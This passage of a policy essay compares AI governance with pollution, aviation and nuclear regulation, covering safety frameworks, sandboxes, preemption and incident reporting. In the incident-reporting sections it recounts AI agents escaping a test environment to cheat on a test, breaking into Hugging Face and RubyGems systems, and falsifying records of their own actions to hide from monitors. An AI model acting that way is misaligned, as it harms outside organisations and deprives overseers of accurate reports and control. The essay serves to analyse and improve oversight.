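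Bennear found that plants under the laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means producing less toxic waste in the first place. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted a broader set of pollution-prevention programmes, and also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect releases. The measure is limited because plants report their own releases and a kilogram of a mild solvent counts as much as a kilogram of a potent poison.

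These studies support the idea that firms can find their own means. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the experimentalist cycle, because a plant can improve by studying its own processes without learning anything from other plants. Bennear made her comparison years after the states had acted, and she could do so because plants across the country already reported to one federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory, in the same units.

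### Frontier safety frameworks

The frontier safety frameworks that SB 53 and the Code of Practice call for resemble a food company's hazard plan. The developer sets a threshold for each danger and commits in advance to a response. But food scientists know what temperature kills salmonella, while AI developers have to estimate which abilities make a model too dangerous to release without more protection, and how much protection would be enough.

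The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives people with only basic training real help in making a known threat, beyond what they could have done with 2021 tools. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

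The response also depends on the type of danger. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the same month, a High rating for biology triggers security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. A High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up OpenAI's own research, triggers only security controls. The framework left the detailed response to a Critical rating for later. OpenAI had to work one out in 2026, when it gave its GPT-6 Astra model a Critical rating for cyberattacks. It said it was taking the same approach it had taken to biology in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards, expanded testing, worked with outside experts and added security controls. It still wanted to make the abilities of such models available to users "responsibly and broadly".

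Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a more rigid design. The policy set capability levels and the protections each required, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. One threshold in the October 2024 version was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights better against theft and build stronger barriers to misuse. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing what it had learned in more than two years of using it (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has sections on industry-wide recommendations,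 a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports, including rules for external review of those reports.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" and tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. The level for biological and similar weapons covers help that a model could give to people with low to medium resources. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough.

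All three companies treat substantial help with a biological weapon as a reason for more protection, but they describe the person receiving the help differently and measure that help against different baselines. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold while a similar one stayed below Google's, and an outsider would not know whether the models differed or only the companies' definitions did. Outside groups score and compare the frameworks, but they can compare the wording more easily than the results.

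Legislators have adopted the format anyway. GovAI describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Democratic experimentalism also turns local practice into general rules, but only after comparing results, and the legislators had no such comparison. A study like Bennear's would need a comparison group of similar developers without frameworks, and an outcome as easy to count as kilograms of chemicals.

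The laws now influence the documents in turn. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its overall approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Officials in California and the EU can therefore read about the same practices in one document. This saves everyone work, but it means the two governments have only one approach from the company to study.

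### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product for a limited time under supervision and adapted rules. A payments company might offer a new app to 500 customers and promise to refund any losses. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first sandbox for financial technology in 2015. By 2023 governments had started about 100, in fields from driverless cars to legal services, according to an OECD count cited in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen 2025). Supporters expect sandboxes to help companies bring new products to market and to show regulators how those products behave, though only the second aim has much to do with experimentalism.

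Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act require every EU member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or share one with other states. A company applies with a system it has not yet put on the market, and agrees a plan with the national authority covering the aims, methods, timetable and safeguards. The authority gives guidance on the law and can halt the test if there is a serious risk that nobody can reduce. The company may later use documents from the test as evidence that it complies with the Act. It avoids administrative fines if it followed the authority's guidance in good faith, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

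The Act also requires national authorities to send the AI Office annual reports on the sandboxes' results, incidents and lessons, which are meant to inform revisions of the rules. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* describes this feedback as potentially as important as the result of any single test. So far there is very little to report. The sandboxes were originally due to open by August 2026. In May 2026 only one of the 27 member states had one in operation, and the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to move the deadline to 2 August 2027. Spain had started earlier than most, with a pilot for which it chose twelve high-risk systems in 2025.

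In the United States, Utah set up an AI office in 2024 that can relax certain rules for a company while it tries out a product, for instance by lowering fines or allowing time to correct a breach. Utah had already used this method in 2020, when its supreme court opened a sandbox for legal services. The sandbox let firms with no lawyer owners fill in marriage and immigration forms, among other things, and had admitted over 30 providers when Nabil described it in a law-journal article. One of the AI office's early agreements covered a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The office studied such chatbots in the same period, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies may do with users' data. Texas has since created its own AI sandbox, which allows tests of up to 36 months.

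Utah's chatbot law is an encouraging case, but ten years of financial sandboxes have left little evidence that regulators wrote better rules afterwards. Allen, a law professor at American University, found that research on sandboxes mostly measures what happened to the firms. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, concluded that the British sandbox helped young firms raise capital and innovate, but warned that this did not prove that sandboxes benefit society as a whole. They could not rule out that investors simply took admission as a sign of official approval.

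Allen gives several reasons to expect that regulators learned less from sandboxes than supporters hope. Firms choose whether to apply, so the regulator sees neither the companies that designed their products to obey existing law nor those that deny the law applies to them. Officials who have selected and guided a firm may want it to succeed, and may come to see the market as the firm does. They may then be reluctant to share what they know with other regulators. A study by Douglas Sarro, which Allen cites, found that Canadian regulators who had taken cryptocurrency trading platforms into sandboxes tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after it had harmed consumers enough to draw public attention.

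Sandboxes have also proved resource-intensive and hard to run across countries. A 2019 report for the United Nations Secretary-General's adviser on access to finance found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. In 2020, an international network of financial regulators invited firms to apply to run tests in several countries at once. It received 38 applications, of which nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. There had been no second round when Allen wrote.

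Allen is a long-standing critic of sandboxes, and the lack of studies does not mean that officials learned nothing, since researchers can count patents much more easily than changes in a regulator's understanding. But her evidence raises the question of whether relaxing the rules adds anything. The 2019 report found that regulators could settle most questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test, and Utah's office could probably have studied chatbots without exempting any of them. Officials also usually tailor safeguards to each firm, which protects that firm's customers but makes it harder to tell whether a difference between trials came from the products or the safeguards.

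Probably no developer has put a frontier model through a regulatory sandbox. The European sandboxes are for finished AI systems, not the general-purpose models underneath, and Spain's twelve participants were all high-risk applications. The package of amendments that moved the deadline would also let the AI Office run a sandbox for the whole EU. That would suit a company such as OpenAI better, since it builds its chatbot on its own model and sells it in every member state.

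Frontier developers already give models to government testers, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), before release. A single institute can run the same test on several companies' models, which most sandboxes cannot do. However, these tests examine the model in a laboratory and do not vary the rules, so they can reveal a dangerous ability but not whether one way of regulating it works better than another.

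### Why states may experiment too little

The fifty American states seem better placed to compare rules, since each can pass a different law. Economists have long doubted that they experiment enough. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) that politicians who want reelection have little reason to try something new, because they take the blame if it fails and other states can copy it free if it succeeds. Suppose testing a rule costs a state $10 million and knowing the result is worth $6 million to each of the fifty states. The test would create $300 million of value, but the state that paid for it would lose $4 million, so each state does better to wait for another to run it.

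States have less reason to try new policies when others can copy the results, a problem Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy examined in *Laboratories of Democracy?* (2009). Its severity depends on how much of the benefit the first state can keep. A governor may gain a national reputation from a new policy, and a state may attract an industry before its neighbours do. Copying also takes work, because officials have to decide whether a rule made for another state will suit theirs. A national centre can encourage trials by paying for them, much as the federal Race to the Top grants did for school reform.

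ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Donald Trump had warned them not to. Their laws lack variety, however. New York brought its law into line with California's before anyone could judge the results of California's. This saved developers from dealing with two sets of requirements, but it also removed New York's ban on unreasonably risky models, the most interesting difference between the two states.

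Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and required companies to guard against discrimination. The federal Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the law's main duties had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Other states now have no results from the original law to learn from.

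### The fight over federal preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Many technology companies want it for AI so that they have one set of rules to follow, but Congress has not agreed. In July 2025, the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Supporters then tried to attach preemption to an annual defence bill. Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, conceded in December that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

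Trump turned to executive power the same month, ordering the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. No court had settled the question by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

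For experimentalists, much depends on what replaces the state laws. In its legislative proposals of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal rule-making agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The proposals would remove some local variation without creating a central body to compare what remained.

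OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes something closer to an experimentalist design, which it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI argues that the states have served as "laboratories" and reached a consensus, and that Congress should now turn the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national framework. The plan would also strengthen CAISI, which would test the most capable models before release, set standards and certify outside assessors. Developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year. Once these measures are in place, OpenAI argues, Congress should override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks, leaving the states to experiment in areas such as youth protection, energy and education.

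A strength of the plan is that CAISI could become the common body that the states lack for comparing how developers manage their risks. The greatest variation in this field is in how companies test and protect their models, and that variation would continue under preemption. The states would lose their role, but the developers would still be local units with a centre above them.

The weakness of OpenAI's plan is its claim that the states have finished experimenting. Three legislatures adopted similar texts in quick succession, and New York's law had not taken effect when OpenAI wrote. Their agreement shows that the requirements were politically acceptable, and perhaps tolerable to companies, but not that they reduce risk. The plan would also give CAISI limited powers. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment,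 the developer could release the model without penalty.

Preemption would also leave future revisions to Congress, which has been slower than the states. A time limit would reduce that danger. Two days after OpenAI published its plan, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft's three-year limit would give Congress a deadline to judge the federal rules or let the states resume regulating. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, a complaint more about the strength of the federal rules than about who writes them.

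In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state frontier laws. General laws would stay in force, along with state rules on deployers and users of AI and on the protection of minors. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a broader draft under negotiation in the Senate in September would override state AI laws but also give developers a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

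The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections has changed the prospects again. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. States could then still run some trials, but only of stricter rules. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as "more protective". If a state replaced written risk reports with surprise inspections, its rules might be stricter or only different, and a developer would have good reason to take the question to court.

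### A few developers and one market

Even if Congress leaves the states alone, their laws may not amount to separate trials. A change in Baltimore's reading lessons affects children in Baltimore, but a developer that releases a model in California usually offers it in Texas and Spain within days, and often at the same moment. People in Ohio benefit if New York's rules make the model safer, and everyone is exposed to any danger that California's rules miss, so a trial no longer comes "without risk to the rest of the country". Several governments are in effect writing rules for the same few products, so if serious incidents become rarer in 2028, nobody will be able to tell which law caused the decline.

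Companies add to the problem when they adopt one policy for every market, as the EU expects many of them to do. A developer could use different safeguards in different states, but the worst harms would cross state lines. Someone in a state with weak safeguards could use a model to attack a hospital's computers in a state with strong ones. Releasing a model to a small group of users first can contain its effects for a while, but the developer eventually wants to sell it to everybody.

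Comparing developers instead of states is difficult because there are so few of them. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Bennear had 31,000 plants to compare. Suppose there are six developers, three using one method of protecting their models and three using another, and that three of the six have a serious incident in the same year. The strongest possible evidence against the second method would be for all three incidents to happen at the companies using it. Even that would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. The companies would also differ in their customers, their models and their willingness to admit to an incident.

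Each developer can run much larger trials among its own users. It could give half of them one filter against requests for help with cyberattacks and half another, then count how often each filter fails. With millions of users, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point would show up quickly. Such a trial can help the developer choose between filters if the misuse is common enough to count, but it cannot show whether the developer's whole approach is better than a rival's. The rest of the industry learns nothing from the trial unless the developer shares the result.

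## Reporting incidents and near misses

The worst harms in aviation and nuclear power are too rare to measure in a trial, and nobody would run a trial that had to wait for disasters. Sabel and Simon describe how organisations in such fields, "where breakdown threatens catastrophe", instead apply root-cause analysis to near misses.

A disaster usually happens when several safeguards fail together. If only two out of three fail, nobody gets hurt, and everyone involved can explain what went wrong. Learning from such a near miss takes five steps. Someone has to notice it and report it, investigators have to find its root cause and warn others who face the same danger, and someone with the authority to change the rule has to change it.

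### How aviation does it

In the autumn of 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines. About six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then changed its rules so that a pilot cleared to approach must now keep the last assigned altitude until the aircraft reaches a part of the route with a published minimum altitude.

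The crash also led the FAA to set up a national reporting system in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began to receive the reports. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also file them. NASA's analysts may phone the person for more information, and they remove identifying details before they share the report. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days still avoids a fine or suspension, provided it was unintentional and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

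NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. Its analysts alert the FAA and manufacturers to urgent hazards, publish a monthly newsletter and keep a public database. Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports does not measure how common a problem is. The reports are more useful for learning that a problem exists and how it comes about.

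A near miss at San Francisco in 2017 went through all five steps. Shortly before midnight on 7 July, an Air Canada crew mistook a taxiway for their runway. They came down to about 60 feet above the ground, over four airliners waiting to take off, before climbing away. A pilot in one of the waiting planes had already called out on the radio. Within weeks, the FAA stopped allowing visual approaches there at night when the neighbouring runway was closed. Controllers instead had to assign an approach in which instruments guide pilots to the right runway.

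The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, looked for earlier causes. One of the two parallel runways was closed and dark that night. The crew expected to see both lit, so they mistook the open runway for the closed one and the taxiway for the runway they were supposed to land on. Their airline had given them a notice of the closure, but it was on page 8 of a 27-page package. The board recommended a better way of presenting such notices. It also recommended longer cockpit recordings, because the plane's two-hour recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation before investigators could hear it. The local fix had taken weeks, but it was seven years before Congress told airlines, in 2024, to fit recorders that hold 25 hours.

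### The Hugging Face incident

AI developers have begun to have near misses of their own, most of them with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other software. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. Roughly 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

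Hugging Face was the first to notice that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

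OpenAI's security alarms went off on 19 July, and a day later its staff connected the activity to the break-in. They told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) published a first account. The company also informed the AI Office, the owners of a few accounts that the agents had used on other services, and the maker of a software product in which the agents had found a flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that week that AI executives were pressing for more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report, which appeared on 26 August alongside a separate report by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

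OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the findings and reads much like an aviation investigation. The immediate cause was that agents cheated on a test. OpenAI's investigators asked why the agents had gone to such lengths, and found that they rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents cheated partly because their training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts.

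The investigators also asked why nobody had stopped the agents. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these tests. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

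OpenAI then began requiring the monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, use tools in training or testing. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also clarified who can stop a test and who can restart it, and it began training models to stop and report when a task is broken.

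### Incidents that outsiders found

On 11 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, somebody uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of software for the programming language Ruby. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. The RubyGems team stopped new sign-ups and spent hours containing the attack without learning who was behind it. Four months later, independent researchers traced the packages to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI confirmed this and said that the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for harmless tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, 2026). LawAI notes that OpenAI had not reported the incident to the AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported another incident, the breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

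A week earlier, some of the same researchers had reported a similar discovery of about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers that people had almost stopped using. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it had not made the episode public and promised a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models.

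The researchers also say that OpenAI had never told RubyGems who was responsible. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reasons that either the company could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and kept quiet. The two explanations would call for different remedies. A company that cannot find its own incidents needs better monitoring before a stricter duty to report would help.

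An investigation in May might have prevented the July break-in. The RubyGems agents seem to have been collecting public information during training, whereas the July agents were looking for test answers. But in both cases agents reached the internet in a way OpenAI had not intended, and then misused another organisation's systems. A root-cause analysis of the earlier case would have had a fair chance of finding the weakness the two incidents shared.

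### What European law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems, such as software that reads X-rays, not for the models those systems are built on.

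The Hugging Face incident fits this definition badly. Nobody was hurt, and the platform is not critical infrastructure in the legal sense. That leaves harm to property, which lawyers seem to understand here as damage to physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice fill the gap by adding "serious cybersecurity breaches", although neither is binding. Their wording could suggest only attacks on a model, but LawAI argues that it also covers attacks by one, partly because the guidelines' examples include a model that copies itself out of a secure environment.

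Under the Code, signatories have five days to send a first report of such a breach, and their reports should include a root-cause analysis. Reports cover near misses only as supporting data, when a developer thinks they are connected to a serious incident that has already happened. The Code does not clearly require developers to report a near miss on its own.

The reporting gap may be wider for models that a company uses only internally, because the Act applies to models placed on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage in July. But the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI considers Sol the more natural trigger for the duty to report. Once Sol brought the incident within the Act, the report had to cover the internal model as well. If only the internal model had been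 involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report to the AI Office. Some lawyers read the Act more broadly, but no court has settled the question.

This gap is like leaving test flights out of an aviation reporting system. Developers usually have their most capable models in-house before anyone else can use them, and may test them with fewer safeguards than customers get.

### What California requires

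California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which count only after serious harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model qualify only if they cause death or bodily injury, and the third kind is harm from a catastrophe large enough to meet the law's definition. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI points out that a developer can hardly judge this with confidence. A developer would often have no duty to report that a foreign state had stolen a leading model's weights, or that an agent had escaped and attacked another company.

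Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53. They only have to give the date of the incident, a "short and plain" description, the reason it is reportable, and whether the model was in internal use. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, cannot use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they decide how much to assess.

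The office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to developers whose models might fail in the same way. The public gets one anonymised summary a year. California's system therefore resembles aviation's in 1974, when United could warn its own pilots about a danger but nobody passed the warning on to TWA's pilots.

Governor Newsom of California responded to the summer's incidents in September with Executive Order N-9-26. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that he was reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order asked for several amendments, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the one in July. The resulting report, which he released on 18 November, proposes wider incident reporting and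 a power for the state to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

None of this is law yet. On 1 December, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report. Wolffe recounts that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting". SB 53's definition has not changed since the legislature passed it, so a repeat of the Hugging Face incident would raise the same doubts about whether the developer had to report it.

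LawAI's own proposals for California follow the aviation model fairly closely. Developers would report certain events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. A company can observe these events, so it would not have to guess at catastrophic risk. Developers would also report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid the duty by not looking. The state could investigate, add categories of reportable events without new legislation and send confidential alerts to other developers. The main practical difficulty is volume. If agents try to get around restrictions as often as they seem to, the state may receive thousands of reports, and it would need analysts who can tell the serious ones from the trivial, as NASA has.

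For Europe, LawAI suggests a "safe harbour" like aviation's, which would protect developers from sanctions for what they report. This would probably bring in more reports, but the analogy is imperfect because the FAA mainly protects individuals, such as pilots, who made an honest mistake, and its protection does not cover accidents. A company decides how much to spend on preventing incidents, so full immunity could let it cut safety spending and avoid sanctions by reporting the incidents that result. LawAI also describes a milder version, in which the AI Office would treat developers as acting in good faith if they report everything, and would concentrate on monitoring them.

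### Is the loop working?

One can read the events of 2026 as a learning loop at work. Less than six weeks after OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, it published a detailed account of its failures, let outsiders investigate, and changed its rules. According to LawAI, by late August Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had also disclosed that agents had escaped their controls. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had hacked outside systems during testing. California ordered a review of its law within two months of the OpenAI incident. By comparison, airlines had no national reporting system until decades after the first passenger flights.

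Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US law and policy, thinks that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants a duty to report, backed by powers to investigate. OpenAI's record supports his view. The company disclosed its part in the incident that the victim had already made public, but it did not disclose the RubyGems and wiki incidents until outsiders had worked out who was responsible. Three cases from one company are a small sample, and Anthropic's disclosures show that some developers report more than they have to. Still, a regulator that relies on voluntary reports cannot know what companies have left out.

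Companies may also become less willing to report candidly as the legal risk of doing so grows. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in August. Bloomberg reported in December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials have good reason to investigate a break-in, but a company's lawyers will notice that the best-documented incident brought the most trouble, and may advise the company to write less down next time. Aviation reduced this conflict by sending reports to NASA and leaving punishment to the FAA, whereas the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules.

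Arnold's view seems to me to describe the system better, even though OpenAI did learn from its mistakes. The steps that worked in July were mostly internal to OpenAI. Efforts to turn one company's experience into a rule for all of them have so far produced only a set of proposals in California and a disputed definition in Brussels.

### Do near misses in AI predict disasters?

Near misses in aviation can indicate quite precisely where and how a disaster will happen. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near Reagan National Airport in Washington came within about one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically on 15,214 occasions. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided there, killing 67 people. The safety board found these figures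 after the crash, in data that already existed. Nobody with the power to change the helicopter route had acted on the warnings.

Such predictions work because next month's flights are much like last month's. The expected number of disasters is the number of near misses multiplied by the chance that the remaining safeguards also fail, and in aviation that chance changes slowly. Suppose that AI agents carry out 100 million tasks in a year, that an agent tries to leave its test environment in one of every 10,000 tasks, and that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. There would be 10,000 attempts and ten escapes. If the next model is better at finding security flaws and succeeds once in 100 attempts, the same number of attempts would lead to 100 escapes, and officials who tracked only attempts would miss the increase.

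Some causes of incidents and near misses carry over from one model to the next. A company that habitually rewards shortcuts in training or leaves tests unmonitored could have a worse incident with a more capable model. Near misses are therefore probably better evidence of weaknesses in how developers work than of how often disasters will happen.

Near misses also predict only disasters that have similar causes. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had been reassured by a low rate of personal injuries. But falls and cuts have different causes from an overfilled tower of fuel, so the injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Similarly, the Hugging Face incident provides a good deal of evidence about agents that escape control and attack computers, but almost none about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.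 A near miss involving such a weapon might be a user whom a safeguard had stopped, and investigators would struggle to tell whether that person could have made it.

AI developers face a further difficulty that airlines do not, because the system involved in a near miss may hide it. Some of the agents in the July incident successfully falsified the records of their own actions. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company already knew what had happened when it ran the check. If later models become better at concealment, the number of reported near misses could fall while the danger grows. Developers could guard against this by planting known misbehaviour in their tests and measuring how much of it the monitors catch.

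## Review by peers

An incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, whereas peers can review a unit's work while it still seems to be going well.

An ordinary inspector compares what a unit does with a written rule. If the rule calls for a weekly pump test and the crew has logged 52 tests in a year, the inspector has no complaint. An engineer who runs the same kind of pump elsewhere might ask why the crew always tests it cold, when in an emergency it would have to start hot. The crew then has to give a reason, which other people can check. Sabel and Simon point out that unspoken skill is hard to pass on to newcomers, and that nobody can rigorously compare methods across sites until practitioners put them into words.

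Reviewers also bring results from elsewhere. Managers whose plant has three emergency shutdowns a year can't tell whether that is good until they learn that similar plants have one. Sabel and Zeitlin add that a single review can show which country's approach works better, show where new skills or staff are needed, and give campaigners material for holding their own government to account.

Peer reviewers may go easy on colleagues who will review them next year, and they may share the mistaken beliefs of the people they review.

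### How nuclear plants review one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Nobody had warned them that a valve had stuck in the same way eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a similar reactor. The operators there had also cut back the cooling before they found the open valve, but their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged.

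Nine months after the accident, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to pass on such warnings and review every plant. Dorf and Sabel describe how the visits worked in the early 1990s. A team of specialists, up to six of them on loan from other utilities, prepared for a week at INPO's headquarters. They then spent twelve hours a day for two weeks watching people work at the plant and "always asking the 'Why?' question". They also checked what the staff had done with INPO's analyses of dangerous events at other plants.

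The reviewers look at areas such as operations, maintenance, engineering and training. INPO then gives the plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. It reports the findings to the utility's board as well as its chief executive, so that managers cannot soften the criticism before it reaches the board. Once a year, the chief executives of all the utilities meet and see how every plant ranks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also receives the results, but the public does not.

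INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Jeff Place, an INPO executive interviewed in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). For about three years, all the plants have reported the same data, so INPO can compare them between visits. It sorts them into four groups by how much attention they need, and nearly 70% are in the group that needs the least. When reviewers find a serious gap, they write up its causes and work with the plant to close it. The utilities pay for all this, and their chief executives sit on INPO's board. To bring in other views, INPO has an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the industry, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

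INPO cannot fine anyone, and its harshest formal sanction is suspending a utility's membership. Utilities accept its criticism largely because an accident at one plant harms them all. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Some of this dependence is financial. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, an accident that exhausts the first layer of insurance can cost the owners of every other reactor up to about $158 million per reactor. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

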